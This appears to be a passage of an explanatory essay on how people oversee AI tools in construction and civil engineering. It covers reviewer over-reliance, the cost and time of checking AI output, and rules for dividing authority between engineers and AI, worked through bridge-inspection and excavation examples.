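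People can catch some errors without knowing as much as the AI agent. If a floor measures 40 by 25 metres and carries 5 kilonewtons per square metre, the columns below it must support 5,000 kilonewtons from that floor. If the agent's report gives a total of 4,200, some of the load is missing. This check takes a minute, but it would not reveal that the agent had assigned the right total load to the wrong columns.

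### Testing the usual remedies

AI explanations are the most common remedy for missed errors, but they often don't help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A plan checker that gives the clause, the measurement and the place on the drawing makes checking easy, because the reviewer can measure the room in seconds. Three paragraphs on why a foundation is adequate may make the reader more confident without making the answer easier to check.

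The quiz experiment supports the same conclusion. Teams were more willing to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they were also drawn to surface features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Confidence scores were nearly useless for choosing between two AIs that disagreed. An engineer could therefore trust an agent because it quotes a design code at length, even if it applied the code incorrectly.

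Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Gor and colleagues' players worked this way. A bridge inspector could rate a deck before opening the software's rating. But the inspector would still do the whole job, so the software would save little time. Inspectors may also stick to their first answer. When a quiz team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AIs agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

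A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 70% of errors independently, together they catch:

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

If two reviewers miss the same 30% of errors because neither knows the relevant rule, the second adds nothing. Showing both the AI's answer first makes shared mistakes more likely. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which the errors of people who corrected automatic labels were more systematic than those of people who worked from scratch. They also warn that agreement between such reviewers can make the work look better than it is. A second engineer would be more useful if they started from the brief, without the agent's report, and estimated a few of the most important results.

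Using another AI as the second reviewer has the same weakness. When both AIs in the quiz gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

### Eight hours for 12,000 photographs

None of these remedies works if the reviewer has no time. Suppose a drone survey of several bridges produces 60,000 photographs, and software flags 12,000 of them as possibly showing a crack. At 20 seconds per photograph, the review takes:

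12,000 × 20 = 240,000 seconds, or about 67 hours

That is a full day's work for more than eight inspectors. Twenty seconds is also quick compared with the average of 48 seconds that Beck and colleagues' participants spent on each of the last seven tables.

If the owner provides one inspector for eight hours, that person can properly review 1,440 photographs, or 12% of those flagged. The table shows three ways to use the day, assuming that 240 of the flagged photographs show a real crack.

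| Approach | Photographs seen | Time for each | Cracked ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1,440 | 20 seconds | about 29 |
| Highest-ranked first, if the ranking puts 80% of real cracks in the top 12% | 1,440 | 20 seconds | 192 |
| Every flagged photograph | 12,000 | 2.4 seconds | 240 |

Nobody can judge a hairline crack in 2.4 seconds, so the last approach only appears complete. Research on milder time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites experiments in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and others in which they relied less.

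Reviewing the highest-ranked photographs first is the best use of the day, but it leaves 10,560 unseen, which may include 48 real cracks. The owner should record the decision to leave them unseen and should not describe the result as a human review of the survey.

The inspector also needs time to check a sample of the 48,000 photographs that the software did not flag, since any cracks it missed would be among these. Checking a random 300 takes 100 minutes. If none shows a crack, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the unflagged photographs do (3 divided by 300). But 1% of 48,000 is 480, so the software could still have missed cracks in hundreds of photographs.

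An owner can also measure how well the reviewer catches cracks, by mixing in photographs whose cracks are known. If an inspector catches 40 of 50 planted cracks, the estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Samsami argues that oversight counts as effective only when someone has demonstrated that it is, which a test like this would do. The test works best if the planted cracks are as faint and as rare as the real ones.

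### Oversight policies in construction

Construction firms seem to be spending on AI faster than they are planning how to check it. A Berkeley Research Group survey from October 2026 found that construction lagged behind other industries on policies for human oversight (Loria, 2026, *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*). Among North American respondents, 37% had spent at least $1 million on AI over the previous two years. Because of AI, 46% had changed their team structures and 38% had retrained employees, while 11% had cut jobs in some areas.

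Other surveys found similar gaps. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) reports that a poll of 125 US construction executives found widespread use of AI but shortcomings in written policies and employee training. Grant Thornton's *Construction & real estate insights* (2026) reports that 79% of construction and real estate boards have approved AI investments but only 40% have AI governance policies. These findings don't show how well people catch AI errors, because a firm with a long policy may still give an inspector only 2.4 seconds per photograph, and engineers at a firm with no written policy may be careful.

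### Whether engineers can check work they no longer do

Engineers have traditionally learned to check designs by doing routine work. Someone who has sized many steel floor beams expects one that spans 8 metres to be roughly 400 millimetres deep, and will question a depth of 200 millimetres before calculating anything. If AI does all the sizing, a new engineer may never develop this sense. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Samsami cites, raised a similar worry that operators who stop using their skills lose the ones they need to take over.

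Recent evidence gives this some support. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which working with AI improved immediate results but left people less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Neither finding comes from following engineers over several years of practice, so the size of the loss in this profession is unknown.

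People also don't reliably improve through routine work. In Purdue's tests, inspectors with more years of experience were no better at finding cracks, probably because inspectors seldom learn which cracks they missed. The quiz players, by contrast, quickly found out whether an AI had been right. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the correct one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end.

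This suggests that engineers can learn to check work they do not routinely produce if someone tells them what they missed. They get almost no such feedback from approving an agent's designs all day, because most of the designs are sound and a fault may not show for years. A firm could give junior engineers designs with planted errors, such as a wall modelled in the wrong material, and go through the results with them the same afternoon. It could also have them size some beams by hand before they see the agent's answer. That would use some of the time the AI saves, which will be hard for a firm that has already promised its clients the whole saving.

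## Comparing the cases: which role for AI, and whose decision

The table compares the six uses of AI. The harm column refers to an error that nobody catches.

| Use | Complexity | What interacts | Main stakeholders | Ease of checking | Can people undo it? | Harm from error | AI's present role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural design | High, since later steps depend on the model | Members, loads, soil, order of building | Owner, architect, engineer, contractor | Easy against listed limits, hard for the model itself | Easily before construction | Collapse or costly repairs | Advises |
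| Plan checking | Low for each rule, but many rules | House, plot, slope | Owner, designer, city or county | Easy for measurements, hard where a rule's purpose matters | Easily before the permit | Delay or an unsafe house | Advises |
| Bridge inspection | Low for a photograph, high for a rating | Steel, concrete, traffic, water | Bridge owner, inspector, drivers | Easy for a marked crack, hard for a missed one | Often, until the crack grows | Closure or collapse | Advises, or shares if people check only marked places |
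| Site alerts | Low for a helmet, high for a lift | Workers, machines, loads, wind | Workers, contractor, regulator | Hard in the seconds available | A stop, yes; an injury, no | Injury or death | Mostly advises |
| Driverless machines | High between machines, with little change | Machines, fresh material, weather | Contractor, maker, client, workers | Easy for position, slower for density | Poor fill, at a cost; a collision, no | Injury or weak fill | Takes over in a fenced area |
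| Project forecasts | High, with thousands of linked activities | Firms, crews, deliveries, closures | Owner, contractor, funder, public | Slow, since results take months or years | A forecast, yes; money spent on it, no | Overspending or rushed work | Advises |

Only the machines that the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture used at Naruse Dam have taken over whole jobs. The plan checker described in the slides for Los Angeles County's *Rebuilding Together Workshop* (2026) has the more modest goal of improving what applicants submit.

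In *What does human machine intelligence mean for civil engineers*, published two years after their original paper, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2023) still found it unclear which tasks AI could perform and in what role. One reason is that a task can rank high in one column of the table and low in another. For example, a complex task may be easy to check, while a mistake in a simple one may kill people. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list 11 characteristics that matter when someone delegates a task. They separate complexity from how much harm a failure would do, how hard the result is to verify, whether it can be reversed, and how much success depends on preference. Most simple rules for dividing authority use only one or two of these characteristics.

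### Less authority as complexity rises

According to the review by Irons and colleagues, automated systems are brittle on complex tasks, and people find the systems' errors on such tasks harder to correct. The argument for giving AI less authority over these tasks is that both the AI and the person checking it do worse on them.

The rule works well for a crane lift over a railway, where a gust of wind or a slow demolition can disrupt every later step. A system trained on a thousand ordinary lifts might have had no example of that night's combination of problems.

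Managers seem to think along these lines. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) ran a survey experiment that asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly assigned each manager to consider either standardised work or complex work that required professional judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who considered the complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They rated human oversight as more important, but only by 0.15 points.

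These are preferences, so they don't show that AI would have done the complex work worse. The firms were in manufacturing and the information economy, not construction. The experiment also varied complexity and the need for judgement together, so it can't show which put the managers off.

Naruse Dam is a counterexample to the rule. Coordinating 14 machines is complex, yet the contractor safely gave them a lot of authority because it had removed most sources of change from the site. Following the rule can also give AI too much authority. Deciding whether a dark line on a weld is a crack or a scratch takes few cues and has few links to other steps, so the rule would give AI a lot of authority over it, even if the weld is in a critical girder and a wrong answer could bring down the bridge.

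The premise about checking also undermines the usual way of applying the rule, in which AI proposes and a person approves. A firm that accepts the premise should have people do more of the complex work themselves, or simplify the work until someone can check it.

### Authority follows independent checks

Under a second rule, AI gets as much authority as an independent check can support. The premises are that an AI's own account of its work is weak evidence, and that a check it can't influence will stop most bad results. The complexity of a task then matters only if it makes checking harder.

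Jiang and colleagues provide the best support from civil engineering. More than half of the designs that a language model accepted broke the code, but none did when a physics program did the checking. They conclude that reliable design depends less on a stronger model than on a check that the model's arguments can't affect.

Two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil show the same principle in use. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each system one rating for what it can do and another for what the company permits it to do. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could carry out the whole job from a single instruction, but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so a person supervises and approves the consequential steps. The company lets it act at all because people can compare its output with known data and reverse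 its repairs.

The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, and it can calculate the size of equipment a well needs. It could act under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise. Software checks individual steps in its reasoning, but nobody can independently verify its conclusions, and a sizing mistake is very hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues give no error or accident figures, so the two cases show how a careful company reasons but not whether its choices made the work safer.

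*HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, makes this reasoning more explicit with a matrix. A manager rates how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has already done this type of task. If verification is difficult, the AI stays in the lowest tier of autonomy or off the task, however capable it is. Even for a well-defined, easily verified task with a mature record, the matrix allows only the second tier if errors could be dangerous, compared with the fourth if they would do little harm.

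An emergency stop is a counterexample to the checking rule. When a worker steps behind a reversing compactor, nobody has time to verify what the camera detected, so under the rule the system would have no authority to brake. Yet braking is clearly the right response, because it can save the worker's life and an unnecessary stop delays work by only a minute. AI can have authority without a check on each decision if acting unnecessarily would do little harm and the person it protects can't wait.

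Relying on checks can also give AI too much authority, because checks cover only what someone thought to measure. A building design can pass a physics program's checks even if its columns are so wide that the owner can't rent out the floor space.

### Authority goes to whoever errs less

Another rule gives the decision to whichever makes fewer errors, the person or the AI. Its premises are that fewer errors mean less harm and that engineers can measure both error rates fairly. The argument is strongest where people are known to perform badly. If software found cracks that most bridge inspectors miss, an owner who let inspectors overrule it out of respect for their profession would put drivers at risk.

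A comparison should include the reviewer as well as the AI:

undetected error = AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose the AI gets 5% of results wrong on a fairly easy task and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors. On a harder task, the AI gets 10% wrong and the reviewer catches only 20%.

easier task: 5% × 40% = 2%, compared with 3% for a person working alone

harder task: 10% × 80% = 8%, compared with 5% for a person working alone

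The AI should do the easier task and the person the harder one. If the AI's error rate is a and the person's is h, AI with review makes fewer errors than the person when the reviewer detects more than 1 − h/a of the AI's errors. This threshold is 40% on the easier task and 50% on the harder one. AI with review could therefore do better than the person on the harder task without any improvement in the AI, if the reviewer had a better way to check its work. If the review stayed the same, the AI's own error rate would have to fall below 6.25%.

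The comparison is unfair if the person's work would normally get a review too. If a second engineer also caught 60% of the person's errors on the easier task, the person's error rate would fall to 1.2%, below the AI's 2%. An owner should compare the whole process on each side, including reviews.

### Adding the cost of harm and review

Error rates also leave out money. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task and may get it wrong themselves. That raises the failure rates slightly, to 2.09% on the easier task and 8.1% on the harder one. The average cost is then:

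cost = failure rate × harm + cost of doing, checking or redoing the work

Suppose the easier task costs $400 by hand and $100 to review, the harder one costs $2,000 by hand and $300 to review, and running the AI costs almost nothing. If each failure costs the owner $1 million, the average costs are:

| | By hand | AI with review | AI without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | $30,400 | $21,012 | $50,000 |
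| Harder task | $52,000 | $81,340 | $100,000 |

The harm is so large that the cost of labour hardly matters, but when the harm is smaller, labour can determine which option costs less. If a failure on the harder task cost $50,000, AI with review would cost $4,390 on average and the person $4,500, so AI with review would be slightly cheaper even though it failed more often.

The person who chooses the method may not bear the whole loss from a failure. Suppose a failure on the harder task costs the owner $1 million but the engineer only $10,000, in a lost bonus and embarrassment. If the engineer values their own time at the same rates, using the AI without review costs them $1,000 on average, compared with $1,150 for reviewing its work and $2,500 for doing the task by hand. Skipping review is therefore the cheapest option for the engineer, even though it is the most expensive for the owner.

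Huang and colleagues show that relying on AI too much can be sensible from a person's own point of view, and that small differences in how well people check can produce large differences in what they do. The engineer in this example, who is neither careless nor biased, starts to review the AI's work only when their own stake exceeds about $17,900, and does the task by hand only above about $53,500. Real engineers also have a professional duty and a reputation, and they rarely know the error rates this precisely. Still, a firm that pays for speed and rarely traces failures to their source gives its staff a reason not to check the AI's work.

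### What error rates leave out

A low error rate doesn't always justify giving AI the authority to decide. nPlan's software might forecast a railway's delays better than the owner's staff do, but that wouldn't justify letting it spend public money on a second crew. Although the forecast has a right answer, the decision to hire the crew depends on what else the money could be used for.

The pattern of errors also matters. A blind spot in widely used software can affect every bridge with the same type of weld, while an inspector's affects only the bridges that inspector visits. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few AI systems makes failures more likely to happen together. An owner might reasonably prefer 30 scattered errors in 1,000 inspections to 20 that all concern the same critical detail.

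The calculation also counts harm equally, whoever suffers it. Suppose two ways of scheduling a job each cause one injury a year on average, but one puts nearly all the risk on the night crew, who work for a subcontractor. That schedule is unfair even though it causes no more injuries than the other. The calculation also doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to it. A crane driver can at least ask how an alarm works, but a family living beside an excavation may not know that software controls the digging.

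People's preferences about AI don't follow error rates closely either. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about 1,000 responses from Americans on 100 tasks, ranging from cleaning a house to medical diagnosis. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task. Their willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust, both in the AI's ability and in its fit with their values. The survey predates today's language models, so attitudes may have changed. But the result suggests that an owner who publishes only an accuracy figure will leave out something many people care about.

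Finally, someone must answer for the errors that remain, and an AI with a 2% error rate can't appear before a licensing board to explain them.

### A licensed person always makes the final decision

A simple way to make sure someone is accountable is to have a licensed engineer make every final decision. The reasoning is that safety requires someone with expert knowledge, the power to refuse and something to lose, and that a licence usually identifies such a person. The rule suits approving a structural design because the decision can wait a few days, a mistake can kill, and engineers in responsible charge are already legally expected to understand the work.

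Requiring a licensed engineer's approval makes much less sense for steering a roller. At Naruse Dam, each machine adjusts its course many times a second, and requiring an engineer to approve each adjustment would halt the work without making it safer. A licence is also the wrong qualification for some decisions. An engineer can explain how a stronger bridge would reduce the risk of closure, but whether to pay for it is up to the bridge's owner and funder.

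The rule becomes workable if the engineer approves the limits within which the AI acts, and takes over the engineering decisions when the AI reaches those limits. Zheng and colleagues point out that when people stop supervising individual steps, failures come more from badly chosen goals and limits than from mistakes during the work. An engineer who approves an AI's limits therefore needs as much time and information as one who approves a drawing.

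### Dividing an excavation by step

Each rule fails partly because it assigns a whole task at once. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until someone can verify the result of each part. If a part is still too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, they would split it again.

Suppose a contractor is digging a basement 6 metres deep beside an occupied building, with a retaining wall to hold back the ground. The contractor has an excavator that can dig by itself, which is still unusual. Nobody could verify the design and digging of the basement as a single task, but the parts are easier to verify.

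| Step | AI's role | Check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find old borehole records and maps | Advises by summarising them | Engineer opens the originals and looks for gaps | Geotechnical engineer, on whether to drill more |
| Describe the layers of soil | Advises on their depth and strength | New boreholes and laboratory tests | Geotechnical engineer |
| Size the wall | Advises with several options | Solver and a second engineer's own estimate | Wall designer |
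| Set how far the neighbouring building may move | Advises on the cost of each limit | Survey of the building's condition | Owner and wall designer, after consulting the neighbour |
| Dig to the approved depth | Takes over in a fenced area | Position sensors and a daily survey | Machine controls each scoop within the contractor's limits |
| Stop when a reading passes a limit | Takes over | Regular tests of the stop | Software, using limits that the wall designer approved |
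| Start again | Advises | Inspection and new readings | Geotechnical engineer and site supervisor |

People and AI share this task mostly by doing different steps. The AI has the most authority over digging and stopping, where sensors can check its work or a mistake would do little harm. It has the least authority over the limit set for the neighbour's building. Dividing that step further wouldn't help, because the difficulty is that people disagree about how much damage is acceptable, not that they lack measurements.

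Splitting the work creates a risk that an error in one part will carry into the next. If the geotechnical engineer accepts a layer as stiff clay when it is really soft silt, the solver will correctly size the wall for clay, the excavator will correctly dig to the approved depth, and every later check will pass. One person should therefore follow the main assumptions from the boreholes to the site, as well as checking each part.

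Dividing a task also takes time. Tomašev and colleagues note that specifying, assigning and verifying a small, safe task can take more effort than the task is worth. An engineer who can read a level in two minutes shouldn't spend ten writing instructions for an agent.

### When the ground is not what the engineer expected

The division of work can become unsafe partway through a job. Suppose the excavator has reached 4 metres when its bucket brings up wet silt instead of clay. Its good record in clay is now weak evidence of what it will do next.

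The contractor needs to choose the triggers before digging starts. They might include water entering the pit, a sudden drop in the force needed to dig, unexpected movement of the wall, or the loss of a sensor. Anyone on site should also be able to stop the machine if something looks wrong, without first explaining why.

A trigger based on movement has to leave time for people to respond:

latest warning level = limit − rate of movement × time needed to respond

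Suppose the wall is allowed to move at most 20 millimetres. An engineer needs three hours to reach the site and assess the problem, and the crew needs four more to install props. If the wall is moving at 0.2 millimetres an hour, a warning at 18.6 millimetres is early enough. At 1 millimetre an hour, the warning must come at 13 millimetres. At that rate, a fixed alarm at 15 millimetres would leave only five of the seven hours needed. The software should therefore monitor the rate of movement as well as the total.

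The response to a failure also depends on what is at stake. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system automatically reassign work after a reversible failure, but would require it to stop at once or call in a person if the failure is critical and irreversible. The plan for the basement might look like this:

| What happens | What the machine does | Who is told at once | Who may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
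| One sensor fails, with no sign of movement | Pauses | Operator | Operator, after confirming that the sensor works |
| Wet silt appears, with movement well within the limit | Stops and moves clear if the ground is safe | Operator, site supervisor, geotechnical engineer | Supervisor, once the geotechnical engineer approves new limits |
| The wall is moving towards its limit | Stops | The same people, the wall designer, the owner and the neighbours | Supervisor, once the props are in and the wall designer approves |

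The ground can keep moving after the excavator stops, because water may still be washing silt out from under the wall. The plan therefore has to include keeping the pumps running, clearing people from the pit and perhaps putting soil back against the wall. The supervisor needs authority to order these measures without waiting for the engineer to arrive. An AI that could only stop the excavator would be of little use at this point.

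During the stop, the AI's role changes from taking over to advising. It can compare the silt with nearby borehole records, estimate how far the layer extends and suggest where to drill. The engineers decide whether the wall needs a new design, and the owner decides whether to pay for a different scheme. If the movement might affect the building next door, its occupants should hear about it before the owner settles who will pay.

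The excavator shouldn't restart just because a reading has dropped back below the limit. Otherwise, a reading that hovers around 13 millimetres could start and stop it repeatedly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods to prevent work from passing back and forth in this way. On this site, requiring a person's approval and a steady set of readings would serve the same purpose.

The AI can then regain its authority in stages. *HAIF* treats a system as unproven at any type of task it has never done, whatever its general abilities. If the contractor treats digging in wet silt as a new type of task, an operator might first drive the excavator remotely, then let it dig half a metre at a time with an inspection after each stage. Zheng and colleagues similarly allow a company to widen or reduce a system's permission without reassessing its capability. That applies here because the excavator's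 capability hasn't changed since the morning, but there is weaker evidence that it can dig safely in wet silt.

This works only if the geotechnical engineer already understands the site when called out to a moving wall, so the engineer should also see the readings on ordinary days.

### Whether some judgement must stay with people

*What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?* (Rustell, 2026) describes an engineer who might have prevented this problem. She reviews an AI's design for a retaining wall. The calculations are correct and the design meets the code, but she looks at the site photographs and says, "I don't like this ground". She remembers a similar site where an unrecorded trench had changed the drainage. Extra boreholes reveal water trapped above the main water table, which the first investigation had missed.

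Rustell, who founded Inframatic.ai, argues that AI can't replace human judgement in four kinds of work: dealing with new situations, defining the problem, weighing values, and using common sense about how people actually build things. Rustell thinks better technology won't change this, because the limits come from the nature of the work. The argument is more credible from the founder of an AI business than from an engineer defending old fees, but it is also a reassuring message for engineers who might buy AI tools.

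The counterargument is that the boundary between what AI can and cannot do keeps changing. Engineers can test whether a system has common sense and can handle new situations. The engineer in the example relied on site photographs and the memory of a similar case. An AI with the same photographs and the records of 5,000 excavations might also have asked for more boreholes. It would still miss a problem that appeared in none of its data, but so would an engineer who had never seen one like it.

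The story doesn't show how often such instincts are right, but they don't have to be right often. If extra boreholes cost £15,000 and undetected water would cost £600,000 to deal with, drilling is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding water is above 2.5%. An engineer whose worries are justified one time in 20 is therefore valuable, even if colleagues remember only the successes. A firm could record each worry before drilling, ask an AI to assess the same site, and see which found more water for the same money. Until an AI does well in such a test, the engineer should keep the power to order more boreholes.

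Under Zheng and colleagues' approach, an AI system can move gradually from advice to control. They expect the oil-field assistant to gain permission to act on small, reversible tasks as the checks on each task improve, and the company can withdraw that permission. Improved checks are a better reason to change what the assistant may do than a new model's general reputation, because they provide evidence from the task itself.

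But judging that evidence takes experienced engineers, and firms may train fewer of them. The managers in Rost and Stephany's survey expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for junior staff than for experienced staff. A firm might then hand more decisions to AI because it has nobody left who can tell whether the AI is ready to make them.

Defining the problem and weighing values are different because they depend partly on who has the right to choose. A better model might describe the choices more clearly than any engineer and predict what the owner would want, but the neighbour could still reasonably object if it also chose how many cracks their house should bear. People can delegate some of these decisions by setting a policy in advance. For example, a city could allow an AI to spend up to £50,000 to avoid each day of road closure. The AI could apply that figure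 to hundreds of jobs, but people would have to choose it, and change it if a closed road turned out to be the ambulance route.
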